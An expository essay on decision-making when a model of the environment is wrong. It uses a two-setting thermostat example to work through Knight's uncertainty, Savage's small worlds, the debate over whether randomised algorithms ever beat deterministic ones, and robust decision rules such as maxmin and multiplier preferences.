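# Unmodelled variability in the environment and randomised algorithms when the model is wrong

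## Noise, ambiguity, model error and the agent's own randomness

Unmodelled variability is variation in an environment that no model under consideration describes. A randomised algorithm is a procedure whose choices depend on a random source as well as on its inputs. A designer adds the algorithm's randomness on purpose and can remove it, whereas unmodelled variability is part of the environment. People easily confuse the two because both make events harder to predict. Decision theorists, statisticians, control engineers and computer scientists have asked whether deliberate randomness protects a decision against a wrong model, and what else might protect it.

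### A thermostat with two settings

An *agent*, in decision theory, is anything that selects among actions, and a thermostat is about as small an agent as one can find. Suppose one sets the heating in a flat each evening for the whole night. The flat, the boiler, the tenant and the weather make up its *environment*. It has two *actions*, low heat and high heat. The result also depends on the *state* of the environment, and the designer has allowed for two states, a mild night and a cold one. A number called *utility* measures how good each outcome is, comfort and fuel bill taken together (the figures here are invented):

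| | Mild night | Cold night |
|---|---|---|
| Low heat | 9 | 2 |
| High heat | 5 | 8 |

A *model* assigns probabilities to the states. The designer uses old weather records to estimate the chance of a cold night at 0.3. This gives the *nominal model*, the single description of the environment for which the device is first set up. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the states' probabilities. Low heat has an expected utility of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 and high heat has 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, so a thermostat that maximises expected utility selects low heat. If it had an outdoor sensor, it would need a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each possible reading.

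The flat will be chilly on three nights in ten. The model gives cold nights exactly that frequency, so this is not a fault in the model. *Modelled noise* is variation to which the model assigns a probability distribution.

The designer may be unsure of the 0.3 probability. If the flat is in a frosty valley, the right figure might be 0.6. Low heat would then be worth 4.8 and high heat 6.8, so high heat would become the better action, as it does whenever the probability is above 0.4. *Ambiguity* means not knowing which of several listed models is right, or which probabilities are.

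The tenant sleeps with the window open on half of the cold nights to avoid condensation. On such a night, high heat is worth perhaps −4, because heat the tenant pays for escapes outside, and low heat is worth perhaps 1. The model doesn't include the window, whatever value it gives the cold-night probability. This is *misspecification*, which means that the true environment is not among the models the agent considers. Suppose the designer resolves the ambiguity by studying the weather for years and establishing that the probability is exactly 0.6. The model then gives high heat an expected utility of 6.8, which leads the agent to choose it, but its true expected utility is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × (−4) = 3.2, compared with 4.5 for low heat.

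A model can also be wrong about something that never varies, such as a wardrobe that always blocks the radiator. The window is unmodelled *variability* because it is sometimes open and sometimes closed. If the tenant opened it because the heating was on, the part of the world missing from the model would be responding to the thermostat, a harder problem that control engineers call unmodelled dynamics.

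Last, the thermostat may have randomness of its own. Say the manufacturer programs it to select high heat on one night in ten, at random, to collect data on how the flat responds. The philosopher Thomas Icard treats such a device as choosing from an enlarged set of options, all the probability distributions over its actions. In the notation of Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, the expected utility of a randomised choice δ is

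E(δ) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ δ(a) U(a, s),

where p(s) is the model's probability for state s, δ(a) is the probability with which the device selects action a, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing a in state s. Under the nominal model the manufacturer's scheme scores 0.9 × 6.9 + 0.1 × 5.9 = 6.8, slightly under the 6.9 for low heat every night, which is the price of the data. The weather enters the formula through p and the device's own randomness through δ. Ambiguity is doubt about p. The window is in neither. It makes the list of states too short and some of the utilities wrong, and nothing inside the formula gives a sign of it.

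### Knight's uncertainty and Savage's small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the best-known early distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. An insurer can pool such cases and turn the losses into a fixed cost. He used "uncertainty" for cases with no group to pool. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a situation so nearly unique that there is no table of similar ones.

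Knight also describes an urn of red and black balls. One man knows that there are three red balls to every black one, while another knows only that both colours are there. Knight concedes that the second man, if he has to bet, must act as though the chances were equal. He also held, more generally, that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated decision, because the person acts on a felt probability either way. This concedes almost everything that later defenders of subjective probability needed.

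Not knowing the proportions in the urn is ambiguity in the sense used here. Both men know which colours to expect. A blue ball would be different, because neither man expects one. Knight comes close to discussing such a case only once, in a sentence added "for completeness" about occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment. His "uncertainty" therefore covers both the unknown proportion and the unlisted colour, and he does not separate them.

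The statistician Leonard Savage published a theory in 1954 that gives a person probabilities for everything that bears on a decision, so Knight's distinction disappears. The person must still decide what to include. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed", and an act as a function that attaches a consequence to each state. Nobody can work with complete descriptions, so people use smaller worlds that neglect some distinctions. If the smaller world is one brown egg out of a dozen, the state "the brown egg is rotten" corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 different states of the whole dozen. Similarly, the thermostat's "cold night" covers both cold nights with the window shut and cold nights with it open. Ignoring the other eggs may do no harm, but ignoring the window does, because high heat has very different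 consequences depending on whether the window is open. An act is then no longer a function of the states on the list.

Savage's remedy for part of this was to divide the states more finely. If a cook does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelette, the two states of the egg, good and rotten, can be split into four to cover both possibilities. The thermostat's designer can do the same with the window. But the remedy works only for doubts that somebody has already thought of. Taken to its limit, it requires a person to foresee every contingency and choose one plan for life, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He thought people could not even plan a picnic that way. He proposed instead to confine attention to a *small world*, in which it is feasible to plan for every contingency in advance. He left the choice of small world to judgment and experience, and said he could not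 formulate criteria for it.

The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads this admission as a limit on the whole theory, one that modern followers of Savage ignore when they treat his axioms as the rational way to decide about anything. In a large world, new information can change the list of states itself, and no rule for updating probabilities over the old list covers that. Binmore remarks that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. Savage's own text perhaps supports only part of this reading. Savage writes that a larger world does no harm in principle, but that people cannot carry out the larger analysis. The difference matters little for the thermostat, because the device is the same whether its designer could not have listed the window or merely did not list it.

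### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Economists working with statistical models have since separated the kinds of uncertainty that Knight grouped together. In his Nobel lecture, *Uncertainty Outside and Inside Economic Models*, Hansen (2013) distinguished risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Slides by Hansen and Marinacci (2017), *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, define risk as uncertainty *within* a model, ambiguity as uncertainty *across* models, and misspecification as uncertainty *about* models, meaning their "unknown flaws". Risk in this sense is the same as modelled noise.

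Hansen describes risk and ambiguity as a two-stage lottery, in which the first stage draws a model and the second draws an outcome using that model's probabilities. He counts every setting of the parameters as a separate model, so the thermostats with 0.3 and 0.6 have different models. Someone who puts a subjective weight w on the frosty-valley model can turn the ambiguity into ordinary risk by merging the stages into a single lottery. The probability of a cold night is then 0.3 + 0.3w, and high heat is the better choice once w exceeds one third. Bruno de Finetti championed this use of subjective probability, but wrote that one should also find out what happens when the initial opinion changes slightly. Other theorists refuse to merge the stages, which leads to cautious decision rules that guard against the worst model under consideration.

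Neither stage accounts for the open window. For a long time, formal theory mostly left such cases out, following the statistician Abraham Wald in assuming that the decision maker's set of models includes the correct one. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and describes the correct model as something everyone says exists but nobody can find. Models are simplifications, so all of them are misspecified in some respect, and the concern is with the errors that matter. A thermostat designer, for example, can ignore the heat a flat loses through the keyhole.

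Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, explain why unknown model errors are hard to reason about. Anyone with precise information about the error would simply repair the model, while anyone who allows for too many possible errors may have little useful left to say. For example, a designer who knows about the tenant adds a column to the table. But if the designer allows for every possible error, including that the boiler cools the flat when set to high, there is no reason to prefer either setting. Useful methods therefore have to assume a limit on the size of departures from the nominal model, without describing each one.

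Departures from a model may no longer count as misspecification once someone has limited them. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that ordinary statistical decision theory can handle them if one treats the enlarged collection of models as the list of possible states. That seems right, and it means that the border between ambiguity and misspecification moves whenever somebody lengthens the list. For example, once the models include the window, what was a model error becomes uncertainty about how often the tenant opens it. The border still matters to an agent that has to act now with the list it has. The same work observes that the enlargements people make in practice often relax strong assumptions only modestly, so many possibilities tend to stay off the list.

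### What counts as a coin

Here, a *coin* is a random source that is independent of the environment and that the agent may use in choosing. Icard assumes an ideal coin, free to use and available with any bias. It is unpredictable, obeys the law of large numbers and is independent of the states, but Icard remarks that a random source can have some of these useful properties without the others. When the agent's model is wrong, independence is the property to check.

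Most software has no such ideal source and instead uses a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long sequence with no obvious pattern. The same seed always yields the same sequence. One of Savage's examples of an uncertain object, the decimal expansion of π, is similar, because a person could in principle work out any unknown digit by logic alone. The thermostat could select high heat whenever the next digit of π is a 7, which happens about one time in ten. Nothing in this procedure is physically random, but neither the frost nor the tenant has anything to do with the digits of π, so for this agent in this flat they serve the same purpose as a coin toss.

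If forty of these thermostats share a boiler in one building and all start from the same digit, the sequence still looks patternless from inside any one flat. But whenever one device selects high heat, the other thirty-nine do too, and the boiler cannot keep up, so high heat delivers little more than low. The neighbours' thermostats are part of the environment, and the digits now predict what they will do. This violates Icard's condition that an action should yield the same utility whether the agent chose it outright or the random device selected it, because high heat chosen outright on an ordinary night would have warmed the flat. Starting each device at a different, unrelated place among the digits fixes the problem, unless somebody learns the starting places and acts on them. Physical randomness is no guarantee either, since an electronic noise source whose bias drifts with the temperature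 would be related to the weather it is supposed to ignore.

Quicksort, a method for sorting lists, shows how random choices can help when they are independent of the input. The algorithm picks one entry, divides the rest into smaller and larger entries, and repeats the process on each part. A version that always picks the first entry is fast on average if lists arrive in random order, which is an assumption about the environment. If it receives 1,000 different numbers already in order, it makes 499,500 comparisons. A version that picks entries at random needs about 11,000 on average for any ordering of those numbers, so the programmer no longer has to assume anything about the order. Random picks don't help, though, if some entries are words that the program cannot compare with numbers.

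The thermostat's window looks more like the words than the ordering. A coin that is independent of the window carries no information about it. But a winter of random trials at high heat might produce fuel bills strange enough to make someone investigate. Icard notes that engineers routinely add random noise to deterministic algorithms and often improve them, although the standard theory of rational choice gives randomising a marginal role at best. This raises the questions of when a coin helps an agent whose model is wrong, and what else helps.

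## The argument that randomising never helps, premise by premise

In standard decision theory, an agent that maximises expected utility never does better on average by randomising. The proof is short, and both sides of the dispute about randomised algorithms accept it, but they disagree about how often its premises hold.

### The proof and its premises

Start from the expected utility of a randomised choice δ and do the sum over states first. Write E(a) = Σₛ p(s) U(a, s) for the expected utility of simply doing action a. Then

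E(δ) = Σₐ δ(a) E(a).

The probabilities δ(a) are nonnegative and add up to 1, so E(δ) is a weighted average of the numbers E(a). An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so some single action does at least as well as δ. If δ gives any weight to an inferior action, the best action is strictly better than δ.

Under the thermostat's nominal model, low heat is worth 6.9 and high heat 5.9, so a device that selects high heat with probability h scores 6.9 − h, which is highest when h is zero. If the chance of a cold night were 0.4, both settings and every mixture of them would be worth 6.2, so randomising would neither raise nor lower the score.

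Icard points out that the proof works whenever the measure of value is convex, even if it is not linear. Convexity means that a mixture is never worth more than the average value of the options it combines, weighted the same way. Showing that randomising is strictly useful therefore requires judging choices by a measure that is not convex.

The result also covers whole algorithms. A randomised algorithm runs deterministically once its random bits are fixed, so it amounts to a random choice among deterministic algorithms, one for each string of bits. Given fixed probabilities for the inputs, at least one of these deterministic algorithms does as well on average as the randomised one. For instance, if lists arrive in random order, a quicksort that always picks the first entry as its pivot does as well on average as one that picks its pivot at random.

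The proof has four premises:

- The agent has a single probability distribution over the states.
- It wants the highest expected utility under that distribution, and not, say, the best worst case.
- The state does not depend on how the agent chose. A night is no colder because a coin selected the heating.
- The agent has enough memory and computing power to find the best deterministic plan and carry it out.

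### A combination lock

In a 2003 textbook that Icard quotes, the physicist E. T. Jaynes wrote that wherever there is a randomised way of doing something, there is also a non-randomised way that gets better results from the same data but "requires more thinking". This is a stronger claim than the theorem, which implies only that some deterministic method is at least as good. The proof also doesn't account for the extra thinking that Jaynes acknowledges.

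Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, defended the same view in *Worse Than Random* (2008). His main example is a lock that takes four numbers, each with 20 possible values, which makes 160,000 combinations. A foolish procedure enters 0-0-0-0 again and again. Entering a random combination each time is clearly better, and opens the lock after 160,000 tries on average. But this can repeat combinations, so there is a 37% chance that the lock is still shut after 160,000 tries. Going through the combinations in order is certain to open it within 160,000 tries, and takes about 80,000 on average.

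Randomising helped because the programmer knew that the combination stays the same, so a guess that has failed will fail again. If the combination changed at random every second, entering 0-0-0-0 forever would be as good as any other strategy. Yudkowsky concludes that randomness improves an algorithm only where some step of it was doing worse than random. Anyone who knows which step that is can use that knowledge to write an algorithm better than the random version.

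He extends the point to noise in machine learning. Suppose a small neural network sees 70 blue cards and 30 red ones, then gives blue a probability of 90% because its training rule reacts too strongly to each card. The programmer shuffles in extra cards, half of them blue, until the probability falls to 70%, so one mistake partly cancels another. But if the cards had been arriving in a regular order, seven blue and then three red, the extra cards would make that order harder to notice. It would be better to correct the training rule and leave the data clean.

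Yudkowsky allows two exceptions. The first is that using everything one knows may take more computing than it saves, in which case a pseudo-random procedure that needs little computing is the sensible choice. The second is that an adversary may be trying to predict what the agent will do. Both are large exceptions, and his critics have mostly argued that they are larger than he thinks.

### Inputs that nobody can predict

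The computer scientist Scott Aaronson opposed Yudkowsky in a debate, but granted the theorem for average-case problems, in which somebody has fixed the probabilities of the inputs. Steinhardt (2014) sided with Aaronson in *The Power of Noise* and argued that fixing these probabilities is often a mistake.

One of his reasons comes from software engineering. Programmers build large systems out of reusable parts, and each part has a contract that specifies its inputs and outputs. A sorting routine, for example, accepts any list of numbers and returns the same numbers in order. If the routine is fast only when lists arrive in random order, its contract has to include a probability distribution over lists. Checking a single list can't show whether that condition holds. A payroll program that calls the routine must also guarantee something about the order of its records, and so must whatever supplies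 those records. If the routine makes random picks itself, the contract no longer needs the condition.

Yudkowsky, whom Steinhardt quotes, answers that finding the right distribution may be hard work, but that once one has it, one should use it and stop preparing for the worst case. That is good advice for someone who has a distribution, but someone writing a sorting library does not know who will call it in ten years or what their lists will look like. Any distribution they made up would be a model based on very little evidence.

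Whether the classes P and BPP are equal is a formal version of the question whether careful thought can always replace randomisation. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some deterministic algorithm answers correctly on every input in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that some randomised algorithm answers in polynomial time with a high probability of being right, say 99%, on every input. Steinhardt argues that if randomness were obviously useless, P would obviously equal BPP, yet whether they are equal was a long-standing open problem when he wrote. Icard reports that most researchers expect them to be equal. Equality would support Jaynes in one sense, but Steinhardt expects any proof to come from better pseudo-random generators and not from careful reasoning about which inputs are likely, so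 the deterministic algorithm would still spread its choices much as a randomised one does.

To show why the deterministic algorithm should be right on every input, Steinhardt imagines an addition program that is correct except that it returns 3 for 1 + 1. Its failure rate is negligible when averaged over all pairs of large numbers, but nobody would use it. Giving simple inputs more weight leads to the same requirement. Under the Solomonoff prior, an input is more probable the shorter the program that produces it. If an algorithm makes any mistakes, a fairly short program can find one by comparing the algorithm's outputs with those of a correct algorithm until they differ, so the input that causes the mistake has a noticeable probability. An algorithm that is wrong with a small enough probability under this prior is therefore never wrong.

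Steinhardt has another example that involves no computing. A seller values an object at $800. A buyer values it at $1,000 but has only $500. They can agree that the buyer pays $450 and receives the object with probability one half, which leaves each of them $50 better off on average. The theorem still applies to each person separately. The buyer would do best to pay and certainly get the object, and the seller would do best to take the money and certainly keep the object. But neither would accept the other's preferred outcome, and no certain outcome within the buyer's budget leaves both better off than not trading. Randomising helps here because two people with different utilities have to agree, whereas the proof assumes one person deciding alone.

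Scientists also use random draws in the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the average of a complicated function from its values at random points. Evenly spaced points often work too, but the estimate can be wrong if their spacing matches a repeating pattern in the function. Suppose a boiler burns for the first ten minutes of every hour. Someone who checks it on the hour will conclude that it never stops, while checks at random times will show it running about a sixth of the time. Someone who knew how the boiler's timer worked could calculate that fraction without checking.

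The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety, is betting that understanding a neural network can replace such samples. In November 2025 ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that for every network design there is an estimator which, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, predicts its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. ARC explains that the estimator may choose at random which parts to examine, but may not assume that the unexamined parts resemble the examined ones. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beat sampling on networks with random weights by calculating how the distribution of values changes from layer to layer. For high accuracy on a network n units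 wide, their method needs about 1/n of the computing that sampling needs, and in some tests it beat sampling by a factor of over 100. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, so ARC opened the problem to a public contest. On networks 32 layers deep, the best methods were mostly variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Many of them did not use independent random draws, though. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a digest by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), includes a test in which such draws had 2.36 times the error of a carefully designed set of points, and another in which a leading sample-free method had about 8 times the error of a designed set. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods like ARC's. Trained networks are harder still. ARC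 does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of learned structure, and its director, Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, gives less than even odds that finding the explanations is feasible.

### Agents that forget

Icard disputes the premise of unlimited memory, using examples that need no adversary, hard computation or doubt about the probabilities. The best-known puzzle of this kind is the absent-minded driver, which comes from a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein that Icard cites. A driver on a motorway must take the second exit to get home, an outcome worth 4. The first exit leads somewhere dangerous and is worth 0. Missing both means a night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

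Without a coin he has two possible plans, always exit and always continue, worth 0 and 1. Suppose instead that he tosses a coin at every exit and continues with probability c. He gets home with probability c(1 − c) and ends up in the motel with probability c², so his expected utility is

4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

This is highest at c = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, a third more than the better of the two deterministic plans.

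The proof fails here because the c² term makes expected utility nonlinear in the mixing probability. If the driver tossed the coin once at home and stuck to the result, expected utility would be linear again and he could not get more than 1. Tossing the coin afresh at each exit lets him act differently at two exits he cannot tell apart, which no deterministic plan open to him can do. But one bit of memory would help him far more than the coin, because he could then pass the first exit, take the second and get the full 4.

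In Icard's own version, a driver meets 35 stop signs on empty roads. At each there is a 10% chance that a patrol officer is watching, and a ticket costs 20. Stopping wears out the car, and the wear compounds, so K stops cost 1.1 to the power K. Always stopping costs about 28.1, and always driving through costs 71 on average. A driver who can count does best by driving through any three of the signs, which costs 27.1 on average. A driver who cannot count does nearly as well by driving through each sign with probability 0.1, for an average cost of 27.4.

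Forgetting also matters in learning. Suppose a tiny device inspects parts from a production line and has to guess whether 1% or 10% of them are faulty, with only two internal states, one for each guess. The best deterministic device starts at 1% and switches permanently to 10% after the first faulty part. It has a 68% chance of being right after 100 parts, but even a line with a 1% fault rate eventually produces a faulty part, and after 500 parts the device is hardly better than chance. The best randomised device also switches to 10% after a faulty part, but then returns to 1% with a probability of about 0.03 after each sound part. Icard gives its success rate as at least 77% for any number of parts above a few dozen. Choosing at random among deterministic two-state devices, whatever the probabilities, doesn't come close to that rate in the long run.

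There is some evidence that animals make the same trade. Icard describes experiments in which pigeons pecked left and right keys. They got more food the more evenly they produced all the sequences of a given short length. When the length was one peck, the birds learned to alternate. When it was two, some learned to repeat left-left-right-right. When it was three, the shortest repeating pattern that produces every sequence equally often has eight pecks. No pigeon learned it, but almost all ended up with pecking that statistical tests could not distinguish from coin tosses.

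These examples show a limit to Jaynes's maxim, unless one counts extra memory as "more thinking". But they have little to do with wrong models. The driver knows the value of every outcome, and the fault rate is either 1% or 10%, as the device's design assumes. If the rate were 40%, the device would still choose between 1% and 10%, whether or not it randomised.

### The weighted majority algorithm

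A procedure for combining forecasts is a harder case for the sceptics, because the randomised version has a better mathematical guarantee and neither version uses a model of the environment. *Learning from Experts* (Charikar, 2013) illustrates it with a stock that goes up or down each day. Every morning, n experts each predict the direction, and the algorithm makes its own prediction. Nobody assumes anything about the stock or the quality of the experts. The aim is to make not many more mistakes than whichever expert turns out to be best.

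The algorithm gives every expert a weight of 1. Each day it adds up the weights of the experts on each side and predicts what the heavier side predicts. In the evening it halves the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Let W be the total weight, M the number of mistakes the algorithm makes and m the number the best expert makes. At the start W = n. Whenever the algorithm is wrong, experts with at least half the weight were wrong, and halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. After M mistakes, W is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. The best expert still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total cannot be less than that. So

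(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M,

and taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ n) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ n).

The randomised version picks one expert each day, with probability proportional to weight, and copies that expert's prediction. Let Fᵢ be the fraction of the weight that is wrong on day i. The chance of a mistake that day is exactly Fᵢ, so the expected number of mistakes, now written M, is the sum of the Fᵢ. Halving the wrong weights multiplies W by 1 − Fᵢ/2, which is at most e^(−Fᵢ/2). Over all days, W is therefore at most n·e^(−M/2). It is still at least (1/2)^m, so

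M ≤ 2m ln 2 + 2 ln n ≈ 1.39m + 2 ln n.

With ten experts, the best of whom makes 20 mistakes, the deterministic bound is about 56 mistakes and the randomised bound is about 32. Charikar also varies the penalty. Multiplying wrong experts' weights by 3/4 instead of 1/2 changes the randomised bound to 1.15m + 4 ln n. This makes almost no difference when m is 20, but it lowers the bound from 282 to 239 when m is 200.

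Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, chose this example because it looks like a refutation of his view. He first rules out the idea that random predictions help the algorithm explore. The stock moves the same way whatever the algorithm predicts, so both versions receive the same information and update the weights identically. The randomised version has a better bound because the deterministic bound must cover a worst case in which slightly more than half the weight is wrong each time the algorithm errs. On such days the deterministic version is certain to be wrong, while the randomised version is wrong only about half the time.

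He then proposes a test in which a quantum device produces the random string, and both the algorithm and an adversary who controls the stock get a copy. The algorithm makes exactly the predictions it would have made anyway, from the same source of randomness, but the bound of 1.39m + 2 ln n no longer holds. Yudkowsky concludes that the randomised version predicts no better. The analysis had allowed the adversary to foresee the deterministic predictions but not the random ones.

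He also warns that a smaller upper bound on errors does not show that an algorithm performs better. If one algorithm provably makes at most 1,000 errors and another at most 100, a better proof may later lower the first bound to 90, and in practice both algorithms may make 8 errors.

The warning is right in general, but in this case the gap between the deterministic and randomised worst cases is real, and no better proof will close it. Suppose five of the ten experts always say "up" and the other five always say "down". An adversary who knows the deterministic rule can move the stock against its prediction every day. After 40 days the algorithm has made 40 mistakes, while each expert in one of the two camps has made no more than 20. The adversary can do this to any deterministic rule, including Jaynes's more thoughtful ones. The randomised version's expected number of mistakes stays below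 33 however the stock moves, provided the movements don't depend on the coin. Yudkowsky's test also correctly identifies the source of the gap, because an adversary with a copy of the string can make the randomised version wrong on all 40 days.

Most stock prices are not controlled by someone who reads the algorithm's code, so Yudkowsky predicts that the deterministic version will do better than the randomised one on real problems, as long as some of the experts are right more than half the time. A small example makes this plausible. If three equally weighted experts are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, while copying a randomly chosen expert gives 60%.

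### When the believed probabilities are wrong

The theorem still holds when the agent's model is wrong, but it is much less useful. Let p be the distribution the agent believes and q the true one. By the same proof, some single action is best under p and some single action is best under q, but these may be different actions. The agent can only pick the one that is best under p, and the theorem implies nothing about how well that action will do under q or whether randomising would do better.

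In the thermostat example with the open window, the model correctly sets the chance of a cold night at 0.6, but high heat comes out best under the model even though its true expected utility is 3.2 and that of low heat is 4.5. Choosing by a fair coin would score 3.85, better than high heat. Low heat would be better still, as the theorem implies, but the designer has no reason to choose it. If the tenant kept the window shut, the same coin would score 5.8, one point less than high heat.

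The same thing happens with the three experts. Suppose the market changes in a way nobody had considered, and each expert is now right only 40% of the time. Their majority is then right 35.2% of the time, while a randomly chosen expert is right 40% of the time. Choosing at random was 4.8 percentage points worse than following the majority before the change, and is now 4.8 points better. In both examples, randomising moves the result towards the average of the available options. This helps exactly when the model's choice is worse than that average, which is Yudkowsky's condition for randomness to improve an algorithm.

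He proposed using the knowledge that a step is worse than random to write a better deterministic step. Someone who knows about the window can do this by correcting the table of utilities, but the thermostat's designer cannot, because under the designer's own probabilities high heat is the best choice and so cannot be worse than random. An agent that maximises expected utility under p has no reason to randomise, however bad p is. Any reason to do so would have to come from a decision rule that does not rely entirely on p.

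Ties are an exception of a sort, because randomising among options that the model rates equally loses nothing on that model. Yudkowsky mentions that a lock with a dial often has some tolerance and will open if each number is within two of the correct one. Suppose the dial is a circle of 50 numbers, the combination has three of them, and a programmer who doesn't know about the tolerance writes a program to search the 125,000 combinations. On the programmer's model, every order without repeats takes about 62,500 tries on average, so searching in sequence is as good as searching in a shuffled order. On the real lock, the sequence takes about 53,000 tries on average, because it makes thousands of tries with a first number that is out of range. The shuffled order takes about 990. A programmer who knew about the tolerance would move in steps of five and need about 500. Shuffling can also do worse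 than the sequence. If the owner never changed a factory setting of 0-0-0, the sequence opens the lock on the first try, while the shuffled order still takes about 990 on average.

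## Decision rules for an agent that trusts none of its models

Statisticians and economists have developed decision rules that rely less on a model than expected utility does. Under the oldest, the agent considers several models and prepares for the worst of them. Later rules add a margin for error in case all the models are wrong.

### The worst model on the list

Wald made worst-case reasoning a general principle of statistics in a 1950 book. Under the *maxmin rule*, the agent chooses the action whose expected utility is highest under that action's own worst model. If Q is the set of models, an action a has the value

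V(a) = min over q in Q of E_q[u(a)],

where E_q[u(a)] is the action's expected utility under model q. For the thermostat designer who cannot tell whether the chance of a cold night is 0.3 or 0.6, the worst cases are 4.8 for low heat and 5.9 for high heat. The thermostat therefore selects high heat, and the designer never has to estimate how likely the frosty valley is.

Wald took the set of models as given, but in 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler derived one from an agent's choices. Expected utility theory includes an *independence axiom*, under which an agent that prefers f to g also prefers a lottery between f and any third option h to the same lottery between g and h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same result in every state, a weaker condition they call certainty-independence. They also assume that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least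 as much as either one. An agent satisfies these axioms, along with routine conditions such as transitivity, exactly when it chooses as if it had a utility function and a set of probability distributions and applied the maxmin rule to them.

Mixing an option with a constant shrinks all its utilities by the same factor and then adds a fixed amount. Certainty-independence therefore means that dividing all the utilities of two options by ten, or adding 3 to each, doesn't change how the agent ranks them.

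The maxmin rule does not account for the tenant's open window. It assigns high heat a value of 5.9, supposedly the least the designer can expect, but the window can lower the true value to 3.2.

### The multiplier rule

In 2001 the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule for an agent that has a single nominal model q and does not fully trust it. They adapted it from control engineering, where it is a close relative of H-infinity design. The agent considers every distribution p over the states but penalises each by its *relative entropy* from q,

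R(p‖q) = Σₛ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)).

This is zero when p and q are the same, and large when p gives a high probability to states that q makes unlikely. The *multiplier rule* values an action at

V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + λR(p‖q) }.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2007) describes this as a game in which the agent chooses an action and "Nature" then chooses the distribution that hurts the agent most, subject to a penalty that rises with the distance from q. The number λ is the penalty per unit of distance. An agent with a high λ trusts its model a lot, and one with an infinite λ maximises expected utility.

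Searching through all distributions looks hopeless, but the minimum has an exact formula. Write u(s) for the action's utility in state s, and define a new distribution

p*(s) = q(s) e^(−u(s)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_q[e^(−u/λ)].

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

u(s) = −λ log Z − λ log(p*(s)/q(s)).

Substituting this for u(s) in the expression to be minimised, and collecting the logarithms, gives

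E_p[u] + λR(p‖q) = −λ log Z + λR(p‖p*).

Only the last term depends on p. Relative entropy is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at p = p*, and

V(a) = −λ log E_q[e^(−u/λ)].

The agent needs only its own model to calculate this. The worst-case distribution p* is the nominal distribution with extra weight on bad states. Hansen and Miao (2018) call this exponential tilting in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*.

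Suppose that, according to the model, a bet has a 0.9 chance of yielding 10 units of utility and a 0.1 chance of yielding −10. Its expected utility is then 8. The alternative is a sure 5.

| λ | Chance of a loss in the worst case | Expected utility in the worst case | Penalty | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.10 | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 5.36 | 1.47 | 6.83 |
| 5 | 0.86 | −7.17 | 7.92 | 0.75 |

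At λ = 5, Z = 0.9e⁻² + 0.1e² ≈ 0.861, and −5 log 0.861 ≈ 0.75. The tilted distribution gives the loss a probability of 0.1e²/0.861 ≈ 0.86. The agent takes the bet at λ = 20 and the sure 5 at λ = 5, switching at λ ≈ 9.9.

Strzalecki points out that ranking actions by −λ log E_q[e^(−u/λ)] is the same as ranking them by the expected value of −e^(−u/λ) under q. This is ordinary expected utility with a more sharply curved utility function, which is how economists describe an agent that dislikes risk. An observer who sees only choices among bets on uncertain events therefore can't distinguish an agent that doubts its model from one that trusts its model and dislikes risk. To tell them apart, the observer also needs to see how the agent treats bets with known odds, such as those on a fair roulette wheel, where there is no model to doubt.

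### Structured and unstructured models

Both rules are special cases of what Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006) call *variational* preferences in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*. An agent with these preferences evaluates each action by the minimum of E_p[u] + c(p) over distributions p, where c is any suitable penalty on distributions. This is the maxmin rule if c is zero for the distributions in a set and infinite for all others, and the multiplier rule if c(p) = λR(p‖q).

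Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use this family for an agent that has several models and believes none of them. They call the models on its list *structured*, because each has some scientific or practical motivation. A climate ministry's list, for example, would be the existing climate models. All other distributions are *unstructured*. Nobody proposes them as descriptions of the world, and they serve only to test how badly an action could turn out if the structured models were wrong. The penalty on an unstructured model depends on its distance from the nearest structured one:

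V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + λ min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

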